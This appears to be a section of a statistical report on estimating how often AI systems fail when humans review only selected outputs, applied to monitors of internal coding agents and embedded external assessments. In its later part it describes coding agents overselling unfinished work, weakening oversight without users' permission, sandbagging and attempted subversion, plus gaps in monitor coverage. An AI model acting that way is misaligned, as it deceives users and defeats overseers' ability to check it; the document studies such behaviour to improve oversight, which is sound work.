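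The estimate can improve further if it uses features that the sampler ignored, as *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves for large samples. If a purely random audit happens to include too many coding sessions, estimating π separately for coding sessions and chats corrects the imbalance. The paper also shows that dividing by the estimated probability is algebraically the same as predicting each outcome from its group's average and then adding a weighted correction for the prediction errors.

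Using the observed shares helps little when failures are rare. In the million-transcript example, with independent draws, it reduces each group's variance by a fraction roughly equal to that group's failure rate. That is 20% for flagged transcripts but only 0.2% for unflagged ones, which account for nearly all of the variance, so the standard error of the total falls only from 637 to 635. A team that averages satisfaction scores, which are rarely near zero, has more to gain.

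Estimated probabilities can also do worse than the true ones when the sample is small. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found lower errors with estimated probabilities in several simulated tasks, although in one of their two robot tasks the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The method worked only when they estimated the probabilities from the same data they were weighting. Probabilities estimated from a separate dataset did worse than the true ones because they couldn't correct for chance imbalances in the data being weighted. Hanna and colleagues prove that their estimator is biased, and that the bias is sure to vanish with more data only if the model can represent the true selection rule. Zhou and colleagues find that adding history to the model lowers the variance in large samples but raises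 the bias in small ones.

Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet (2017), in *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators*, identify another limit. Averaging the observed rewards for each action, which amounts to using estimated probabilities, is best when an action always earns the same reward. When rewards are very noisy, weighting by the true probabilities is better because it gives less influence to actions that happen to appear only a few times in the log. A review team would see this in small groups. If a group has 400 outputs, each selected with probability π = 0.005, reviewers should read about two. If they read only one and it is a failure, weighting by the observed share (1/400) counts it as 400 failures, while weighting by the true π counts it as 200.

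### Why the true values are still worth keeping

*Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* recommends dividing by an estimated probability even when the true one is available. An analyst whose log holds both π and the features can follow this advice or divide by π instead, but an analyst without π has to rely on an estimate.

The true values also improve the estimate. Hirano and colleagues suggest starting the model from the known probability, so that it has to learn only how the actual draws departed from it. In groups too small to give a reliable share, the analyst can use the recorded π directly. The team also needs the recorded π to notice skipped reviews, because the observed share already reflects them.

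### When something that drove selection is missing

An automated recommender's inputs determine what it shows, so a complete log should always be possible. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary engineering work can still prevent one. In its example, a team personalizes recommendations with one feature, adds a second and sees better results, then drops the second because it is too much trouble to maintain. The team trains the simpler model on the latest day's log, as usual, but the system was still using both features that day, so the model misjudges which items people like. In the paper's simulation, the click rate drops for a day and then recovers, because the next log comes from a system with one feature.

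An A/B test can make the problem last if the team trains both versions on their combined log, because the simpler version keeps learning from choices that depended on a feature it doesn't use. Giving each version its own log fixes this but leaves less data for each. Teams can also cause the problem for each other, for example when one predicts clicks and another predicts sales from a different set of features.

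These teams still have the missing feature somewhere, so they can correct the estimate once they notice. Jeunen and London consider logs where it is gone. They give the error that results from dividing by an estimated propensity p̂(a), which ignores a context x, instead of the true propensity p(a | x):

error = E[ r × h(a | x) × (1/p̂(a) − 1/p(a | x)) ]

Here r is the reward and h is the target policy. The formula adds up the differences that result from giving each reward the wrong weight. It includes the true propensity, so nobody can calculate the error from the log alone.

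Their example has two actions and two kinds of user. The niche action always gets a response from 40% of users and never from the other 60%. The broad action gets a response from 70% of users of either kind. The logging policy chooses the worse action for the user 10% of the time and the better one otherwise. Ignoring random variation, the log of 10,000 visits would contain the following.

| Kind of user | Action | Visits | Responses | True propensity |
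|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | Niche | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0.9 |
| Niche | Broad | 400 | 280 | 0.1 |
| Other | Niche | 600 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Other | Broad | 5,400 | 3,780 | 0.9 |

Suppose the log doesn't record the kind of user. The niche action appears on 4,200 of 10,000 visits, so its estimated propensity is 0.42. (One of the paper's tables implies 0.58, apparently because it swaps the sizes of the two user groups.) Dividing its 3,600 responses by 0.42 gives an estimated 8,571 responses from 10,000 visits, a rate of 0.857. The broad action is estimated at its true rate of 0.7, so the niche action seems better. With the true propensity of 0.9, the niche action's estimate is 4,000 responses, a rate of 0.4. Showing it to everyone would lose almost half of the responses the broad action would get.

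More randomness in the logging policy would help, but a larger log would not, because the example already leaves out sampling error. With these numbers, the estimate ranks the actions correctly once the logging policy takes the worse action more than about 22% of the time. At 50%, the choice no longer depends on the kind of user, and the error disappears.

The statistical checks on logged propensities don't detect the problem. The count of each action automatically matches its estimated propensity, because the analyst calculated the propensity from that count. Jeunen and London also prove that the average importance weight is still 1 for any target policy. For a policy that always shows the niche action, 42% of visits have a weight of 1/0.42 and the rest have a weight of zero, so the average weight is 1.

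The same thing can happen in a review queue. Suppose reviewers glance at previews to choose which of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts to open, and the log doesn't save what they saw. About 90,000 previews look odd. Reviewers open 3% of those transcripts and find 27 failures, and they open 0.25% of the other 900,000 and find two. The right estimate is 27/0.03 + 2/0.0025 = 1,700 failures. An analyst who sees only that reviewers read 4,950 of the 990,000 transcripts will divide all 29 failures by 0.005 and get 5,800. The analyst's weights still add up to 990,000, as they should, so checking their total doesn't reveal the error.

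### The PRISM experiment

In their PRISM experiment, Kawano and colleagues oversampled responses that users had rejected, and the average stayed wrong no matter how many labels they collected. Each PRISM participant's opening prompt goes to up to four models. The participant rates every response from 1 to 100 and chooses one model to continue with. On each later turn, the participant rates two more responses and chooses between them. The researchers divided the dataset's 68,371 rated responses into 63 groups.

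Participants rated the responses they chose 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. The researchers sampled chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones and repeated this 100 times. The bias was similar to that of a typical opt-in online survey panel.

If two in five responses were chosen ones, for example, the true average would be about 65 and the sample average about 61. Larger samples only narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value, so the intervals contained the true average less often as the sample grew. The selection was hard to detect because the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was in the sample was only about 0.03 when the sample was 5% of the data.

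AI predictions didn't fix the estimates either. Kawano and colleagues used *prediction-powered inference*, which corrects AI ratings of every response using the errors found in the human-rated sample. When that sample is lopsided, the errors found in it are too. Their AI judge rated chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while participants rated them about 28 points higher. With two in five responses chosen, the predictions would remove about 0.7 points of a 3.7-point bias.

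PRISM records which responses participants chose, so an analyst who knew that these choices had driven selection could correct for it. The experiment shows what happens when the analyst doesn't know, which may be the usual situation in a real queue. Kawano and colleagues point out that the labels alone are not enough to check a theory of how the outputs were selected. They suggest combining flagged conversations with a random sample, which guards against the bias.

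### What sensitivity analysis can offer

If a team can't recover π and can't draw a new sample, it can still work out how wrong its estimate might be. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst assumes a limit on how strongly the missing information affected selection and calculates the range of results consistent with that limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting the estimate if the range is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide.

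*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the common *marginal sensitivity model*, in which a number Λ limits how far hidden factors can shift the odds of selection. If Λ = 1, hidden factors don't shift the odds at all. If Λ = 2, an output's true odds of review can be anywhere from half to twice its estimated odds.

Suppose the team with a million transcripts knows how it sampled the flagged ones but has lost all record of how reviewers chose the 4,950 unflagged ones. It estimates a π of 0.005 for these, so each of the ten unflagged failures counts 200 times. The table shows the possible results for several values of Λ, without allowing for chance.

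| Λ | Weight of each unflagged failure | Unflagged failures | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 134 to 300 | 1,340 to 3,000 | 40% to 60% |
| 2 | 101 to 399 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 33% to 67% |
| 3 | 67 to 598 | 670 to 6,000 | 25% to 75% |

These ranges are much narrower than the one for a team that never reviewed unflagged transcripts, whose recall could be almost anything. They can support a modest conclusion, such as that the detector misses at least a quarter of all failures if Λ is at most 3.

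Λ is difficult to choose because it can't be determined from the log. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* leaves the choice to policymakers' prior beliefs about how much is missing. In the preview example, a team that believed Λ = 2 would calculate a range of about 2,900 to 11,600 failures, which excludes the correct figure of 1,700. The range includes 1,700 only when Λ is at least about 3.5, and the reviewers' actual preference for odd previews corresponds to a Λ of about 6.2. A team can choose a plausible value by measuring how much a recorded feature, such as length, shifted the odds of review and considering whether the missing feature could have shifted them more.

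A single limit may also fit some outputs badly. *PUID* (2026) criticizes a recommender method for applying one limit to all users and items. Hidden factors probably matter more where the system has recorded little, so the limit is too tight for sparse records and too loose for detailed ones. A review team could set a higher Λ for months in which it saved fewer fields.

*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) puts limits on the outcomes instead of the odds of selection. In its example, a population has six units with values between 0 and 1, and the sample contains three of them, with values 0.1, 0 and 0.2. The population average is 0.05 if the other three values are all 0, and 0.55 if they are all 1. To narrow this range, the analyst assumes that the average of the missing values is within K of the sample average, 0.1. With K = 0.2, the population average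 is between 0.05 and 0.2. The true average is 0.417, so a K of 0.2 is far too small.

A team can compare K with the gap a random draw would produce. If 0.2% of unflagged transcripts are failures and reviewers read a random 4,950, then in 95% of such draws the failure rates of the read and unread transcripts will differ by less than about 0.13 percentage points. A team that can't show its selection was random should assume a larger gap.

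Other facts about the population can tighten the range. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses survey response rates and population averages to do this. In the transcript example, knowing that the detector left 990,000 transcripts unflagged puts the unflagged failure rate between 0.1% and 0.4% when Λ = 2. Without that total, every failure could have the highest possible weight and every other transcript the lowest, or the reverse, and the range would be 0.05% to 0.8%. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (2017) narrows such ranges by assuming that the outcomes follow a particular kind of distribution, such as a bell curve. This could help with severity scores, but not with yes-or-no labels, which have no such shape.

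Reading more transcripts chosen in the same undocumented way doesn't narrow the range for a given Λ. If reviewers read ten times as many unflagged transcripts and found 100 failures, chance would affect the estimate much less, but the range for Λ = 2 would still be about 1,000 to 4,000. If the transcripts still exist, it would be better to review a random sample with a recorded π instead.

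## Whether AI oversight needs this record

The argument for recording inclusion probabilities in AI oversight has four premises:

1. People review only a selected part of a model's outputs.
2. Selection is related to failure.
3. Companies and outside assessors use the reviewed outputs to make claims about all outputs.
4. The probability is cheap to record at selection and often impossible to recover later.

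If all four are true, a pipeline should record π whenever it selects or skips an output. But any of them can be false. If people read every output, π is always 1. If a team draws conclusions only about the outputs it read, it has nothing to weight. If selection is unrelated to failure, the plain average is right, though the team still needs a record of the selection to show this.

The second premise can be stated exactly. In large samples, the failure rate among reviewed outputs exceeds the true rate by

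Cov(π, y) / average π

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the covariance measures how far π and failure rise together across all outputs. In the million-transcript example, the covariance is 0.000382 and the average π is 0.00695. The error is therefore 5.5 percentage points, which is the gap between the raw 5.9% and the true 0.4%. When reviewers read only a small share of outputs, the average π is small, so even a weak link between selection and failure can produce a large error. In the PRISM experiment, a correlation of about 0.03 was enough to keep the average wrong.

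The premises support recording π, but they aren't enough to show that a team should review outputs at random, which takes reviewers' time. A team that reads all flagged outputs and no others can log π as 1 for flagged outputs and 0 for the rest, so readers can see which outputs its figures leave out. The team needs random review only if it also wants to know about those outputs. Most of the objections below are about the time random review takes.

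### AI monitors already read nearly everything

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that an AI monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to everything the agents saw and did, including their reasoning, and OpenAI sent the more severe cases for human review within 30 minutes. According to IT Brief Australia, the system monitored tens of millions of agent sessions in five months. No real session triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system.

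A monitor that checks every trajectory can support much stronger claims than human review of a sample. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of some kind of failure and finds none in 20 million trajectories. At 95% confidence, the expected number of such failures is then below 3/0.8, or about four. If people read a random 3,000 of those trajectories and found none, there could still be 20,000 failures.

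But the first figure depends on the 80% catch rate. If the monitor catches only 1% of these failures, the limit is 300 instead of four. To measure the catch rate on failures that arise in normal use, somebody has to look for them in the outputs that the monitor passed. Under the arrangement that SecurityBrief New Zealand described, people at OpenAI saw only flagged sessions, so they did not check those outputs.

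OpenAI did compare the monitor's flags with employee reports. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. If there were 50 such reports and they were a random sample of all failures, catching all 50 would put the monitor's recall above 94%. But employees report only the failures they notice, and those are probably easier for a monitor to detect too.

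By late October, the system had more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If each layer passes on only what it flags, missed failures accumulate. For example, if four layers each independently pass on 90% of the failures they receive, people see only 66% of the failures. A random sample taken before the first layer would show what share of failures the layers miss in total. OpenAI also lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates the system.

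Coverage can also be uncertain. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise inside OpenAI by one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one of Redwood Research, a safety organization. One of their main aims was to estimate the fraction of agent activity that the monitors read. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives their estimate that about 10% of the eligible traffic from internal Codex coding agents went unmonitored between May and July, a gap OpenAI has since fixed. The estimate was very uncertain because the company's logs lacked the necessary data, the situation described in the fourth premise.

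### Why alert counts are not failure rates

A thousand alerts in tens of millions of trajectories is a rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. This rate doesn't measure how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because the count includes deliberate tests and possibly false alarms, and leaves out any misbehavior the monitor missed.

The number of alerts also depends on how the company set up the monitor. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) discusses an Anthropic incident report in which an AI reviewer flagged about 1% of a model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results. An analyst with only the two alert counts might conclude that the model had become fifty times worse.

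The Rogan–Gladen formula, used earlier to correct reviewers' labels, also applies to a monitor's flags. It comes from adding up the two ways in which an output can get a flag:

share flagged = r × p + f × (1 − p)

The share of outputs flagged is pr + (1 − p)f, where p is the true failure rate, r is the share of failures that the monitor flags, and f is the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives (share flagged − f)/(r − f). When failures are rare, nearly all outputs are good, so mistaken flags can make up most of the total even if f is small.

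*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) provides realistic detection rates for AI auditors. Hall and Thompson gave AI models agent transcripts that human reviewers at METR had already labeled. With thresholds that allowed 5% false positives, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a benchmark task) and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding one's abilities). The sandbagging cases mostly came from models that researchers had told to sabotage their tasks, so the 80% figure may not carry over to normal use.

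The table shows what an auditor with r = 98% and f = 5% would do at different failure rates.

| True failure rate | Share flagged | False alarms per real catch |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 8.1% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 5.09% | 51 |
| 0.001% | 5.001% | 5,100 |

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarizes the study as finding 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which matches the first row. That ratio would be far worse in traffic where misbehavior is rarer.

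Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested can't be relied on to catch nearly every case, but look extremely useful for estimating how common bad behavior is. The table suggests that these estimates become unreliable when bad behavior is rare. Between the last two rows, the true rate falls by a factor of 100, but the share flagged falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If an auditor flags 5.09% of outputs, the corrected failure rate is 0.1% when f is 5%, 0.2% when f is 4.9%, and below zero when f is 5.1%. To know f to within a tenth of a percentage point, a team would have to run the auditor on about 180,000 outputs it knows to be good.

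A stricter threshold lowers f but usually also lowers r. The other option is to have people review random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged outputs, as in the million-transcript example. The team can then estimate the failures in each group directly without knowing f, though it still needs to know π. A monitor that reads everything makes the human sample more informative by sorting the outputs into groups, but it doesn't replace that sample.

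Human reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter when failures are rare. If reviewers wrongly label one good output in a thousand as a failure and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, they will report about 100 false failures for every real one. They still report few failures in total, so a second reviewer can check every one. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, this lowers the false-positive rate from one in a thousand to one in a million. However, both reviewers have to recognize a real failure to confirm it, so if each recognizes 90%, together they confirm 81%. The false-positive rate also falls less if both reviewers find the same outputs confusing.

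Monitors also sometimes return no label. Two of the newest models that Hall and Thompson tried, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. If a monitor refuses only some transcripts, perhaps those with the most alarming content, a pipeline that treats a refusal as "not flagged" will hide them.

### Oversight exists to catch incidents

A security team trying to stop an agent from deleting a database has little use for an unbiased failure rate. It should spend its time on the most suspicious sessions, and random review takes time away from them. In the million-transcript example, reviewers found 10 failures in 4,950 random unflagged transcripts. If they had read 4,950 more flagged transcripts instead, they would have found about 990.

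This objection holds for a team that only investigates incidents, because the team can respond to a confirmed failure without knowing how many others that failure represents. But companies also make broader claims. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence if they are to continue safely. One of these, that models never tried during internal deployment to subvert the company's means of aligning and controlling them, is a claim about every output.

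A random sample of sessions can put an upper limit on how often something happened, but no sample can show that it never happened. A monitor with known recall that checks every session can set a much lower limit. Reviewing only the most suspicious sessions puts no limit on how often it happened in the rest.

Catching incidents also depends on estimating how many failures the team is missing and where, because the team needs that estimate to decide whether to lower its threshold, replace its monitor or hire more reviewers. If reviewers in the example had read only flagged transcripts, they would have caught more failures that month, but the team would have had no evidence that its detector missed as many as it caught.

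If auditing 4,950 random transcripts takes too much reviewer time, the team can audit fewer. With 1,000, it would expect to find two unflagged failures, which is too few for a good estimate but enough to suggest that the detector misses some. Saving each transcript's selection probability takes no reviewer time away from incidents, whatever the size of the audit.

### Random review finds nothing when failures are rare

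Suppose one output in 100,000 is a failure. A team that reviews 1,000 random outputs will find 0.01 failures on average, so about 99 teams in 100 will find none. Finding none only shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That limit is 300 times the true rate and would allow 60,000 failures in 20 million outputs. The worst failures are probably among the rarest, so random review is least likely to find them.

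YouTube has the same problem with videos that break its rules. Liu, in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains that an estimate with a relative error of at most 20% takes roughly 100 positive labels, and that random samples for YouTube's rarer policies often contain none. YouTube therefore samples videos with high classifier scores more often and corrects for this afterward. If g(s) is the share of videos with score s that break the rules, the best design makes a video's chance of selection proportional to

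p × √g(s)

where p is the video's weight in the final measure, such as its share of views. This is the square-root rule described earlier for logging policies, with the weight p added. Liu then estimates the violation rate within each range of scores and combines the ranges according to their known sizes. The method more than tripled the number of positives in the sample and narrowed the interval by over 30%. Pinterest's gains from sampling by score were larger still.

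To see how far this would help when 1 in 100,000 outputs is a failure, suppose a company has 20 million outputs, 200 of them failures. Its detector gives high scores to 20,000 outputs, which include 150 of the failures. Reviewers have time for 1,000 outputs.

| | High scores | All other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 20,000 | 19,980,000 |
| Failures | 150 | 50 |
| Reviews in a simple random sample | 1 | 999 |
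| Reviews under the square-root rule | 52 | 948 |
| Failures found in a simple random sample | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| Failures found under the square-root rule | 0.39 | 0.002 |

Sampling by score finds 39 times as many failures as random sampling, but still fewer than one on average. The true total is 200, and the standard error of the estimated total falls from 2,000 to about 1,050. Reducing it to 40 would take more than 2 million random reviews or more than 600,000 reviews weighted by score. So the objection is right that a small human team can't measure a rate this low, with or without π.

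The team can get a useful range instead. If it reads all 20,000 high-scoring outputs and a random 30,000 of the others, it will find the 150 failures in the first group and probably none in the second. If it finds none in the second, the outputs it didn't read could still contain up to about 2,000 failures, so the total is between 150 and about 2,150. An analyst can calculate the upper limit only from a record of how reviewers chose the 30,000.

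Liu also describes weaknesses in sampling by score. They are worst among low-scoring items, which such a sample mostly avoids. If past samples contained no violations in some range of scores, a simple estimate of g there is zero, and the next sample will skip that range. As in the million-transcript example, samples that happen to contain few violations also look too precise. In a simulation with 1,000 reviews, samples with no violation in the low-risk group had a standard error about 40% too small. Ordinary 95% intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. YouTube instead uses the stratified Wilson interval, which works better with small counts.

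One of Liu's remedies is to reserve part of the reviews for a plain random sample:

chance of selection = λ × (chance in a random sample) + (1 − λ) × (chance under the score rule)

With λ at 0.2, for example, no item counts more than 1/0.2 = 5 times as much as it would in a simple random sample. This limit protects an estimate against failures that the detector doesn't recognize, although reviewers still have to see some of them. Recommended values of λ are between 0.1 and 0.5.

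Unfinished reviews are a problem here too, because reviewers who want to remove bad videos quickly review low-scoring ones last. Liu corrects for this within each score range, much like the earlier correction for skipped long transcripts. Liu still advises waiting until few verdicts are missing, because violations may take longer to verify.

### Reading more outputs costs money and privacy

Agent transcripts can be extremely long. METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. Hall and Thompson report that METR delegated much of the reading to AI and spent roughly $400,000 on it. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens (about 750,000 words), so auditing 4,950 transcripts of that length would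 take almost 250,000 hours.

A team in this position can't have people read whole transcripts. It can sample short passages instead, but that makes each π much smaller. If it selects 0.5% of transcripts and then reads one passage in a hundred, π for a passage is 0.00005 and each failure found counts 20,000 times. Reviewers also can't recognize some failures without seeing the whole session. It is probably more practical to have an AI model read every selected transcript and have people check a random sample of its verdicts, recording the selection probability at both stages.

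The loss of privacy is harder to quantify. A company has some reason to open a conversation that a monitor has flagged, but in a random audit its reviewers mostly read conversations in which nothing is wrong. If π is 0.005, someone who has ten conversations a month has about a 5% chance each month that a stranger will read at least one. A company may reasonably decide that this rate is too high for private chats but acceptable for its own coding agents.

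The company can then lower π, remove identifying details as Pinterest does, or exclude some conversations. Each choice makes the estimate less precise or narrows what it covers. If the company never opens medical conversations, for instance, it should log their π as zero, count them, and say that its failure rate excludes them. Not logging π would save reviewers no time and do little for privacy.

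### Users and models keep changing

Weights based on selection probabilities correct for which outputs reviewers read, but they can't be used to predict next month's failure rate from last month's. AI companies replace their models often, so by the time a team has measured a model carefully, its users may have switched to a newer one.

An analyst can predict the effect of some changes from the old log. In the earlier example, coding sessions made up 10% of traffic and failed 10% of the time, while chats made up the other 90% and failed 1% of the time, for an overall failure rate of 1.9%. If coding grows to 30% of traffic and nothing else changes, combining the old rates in the new proportions gives an overall rate of 3.7%. But if a new model fails on half as many coding tasks, the old log will not show it, and the team has to draw a new sample.

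Recorded probabilities help a team tell a change in its reviewing from a change in the model. Suppose that in the month after the million-transcript audit, reviewers have more time and read 4,000 flagged transcripts instead of 2,000. The model's outputs are no different, but the raw failure rate among reviewed transcripts rises from 5.9% to 9.1% because flagged ones now make up a larger share. The weighted rate stays at 0.4%. Without the recorded probabilities, the team couldn't calculate the weighted rate and might blame the model for the increase.

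A sampling rule can also become inefficient as conditions change. Liu notes that people who upload forbidden videos may learn to make ones that get low scores, so the share of violations at a given score shifts over time. YouTube can give recent data more weight when it sets the sampling rates, and keep the score ranges broad so that fewer videos change ranges when the classifier changes. An outdated rule makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, so weighting doesn't depend on stable conditions the way a forecast does.

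### What a study of 8,600 coding sessions can show

Few measurements of failure in normal use have been published so far. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes one by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. An AI judge read about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and some from Transluce's own work. It looked for overselling, such as declaring an incomplete task done, and for weakening of monitoring or review without the user's permission. The judge also marked cases as severe if they were blatant or had serious consequences.

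| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe weakening of oversight | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The study avoids one of the main problems in review queues, because the judge read sessions without waiting for a flag or a complaint. At the study's rate of 1.8%, a random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain about 18 severe cases, so failures of this kind are not too rare for random review to find.

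A false-positive rate of 1% would still account for more than half of the 1.8%, but the results from Transluce's own sessions suggest the judge's rate was lower. A judge with reasonable recall can't have a false-positive rate above the share of sessions it flags, so the rate on those sessions was at most about 0.1%. If the rate was the same on SWE-chat, only about five of its 86 severe overselling cases were false positives. However, the two collections differ, and the judge may have made more errors on unfamiliar projects.

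Pooling the two collections would give a severe overselling rate of about 1.1%, but that number depends on how many sessions came from each. The 1.8% rate describes SWE-chat. To apply it to coding agents in general, an analyst would have to know how likely a session was to end up in that dataset, or assume that this likelihood was unrelated to failure.

Zhang also breaks the results down by model but warns that comparisons between models are unreliable, because each model ran on a different, non-random subset of the data. A model with a high rate may have had harder tasks. Recommender systems have the same problem when comparing articles. If a company routed some sessions to models at random and logged the probability of each choice, it could compare the models fairly. Logging the inclusion probability for review wouldn't be enough, because it describes how sessions were chosen for people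 to read, not how they were assigned to models.

### What outside assessors would need

In September 2026, AI companies committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that such assessments run continuously, cover the monitoring of internal agents, and produce detailed reports at least quarterly. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

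Apollo Research's proposals are the most explicit about what assessors should check. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this approach to monitoring with six claims. The first is that monitors are in place wherever the company uses its models internally. The second is that these monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which a model runs within the company but outside its developers' control.

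An assessor needs a count of all outputs from a source other than the monitor to check the first claim, because the monitor's log doesn't include outputs that never reached it. The second claim is partly about events that may never have happened, so much of the evidence has to come from tests with planted cases. The assessor can get more evidence by reading a random sample of the real outputs that the monitor passed.

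Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI. One of their four questions is whether models attempt subversion during internal deployment. If all six only read random sessions, at 20 a day each, they would read about 10,000. Finding no attempts would limit the rate to about 3 in 10,000, but at that rate 20 million sessions could still contain 6,000 attempts. The team will therefore have to rely mostly on monitors and on sampling by score, and will need the scores, thresholds and versions as well as the selection probabilities.

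The company's control over access can itself become a selection step. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Transluce will see selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so its public findings will cover only released ones.

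Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. These disclosures show readers which material the assessors couldn't access, much as a logged π of zero does for individual outputs. They don't show how a company chose the transcripts it handed over. An assessor could remove that uncertainty by asking for a numbered list of all transcripts and drawing the sample with a seed that the company doesn't know in advance.
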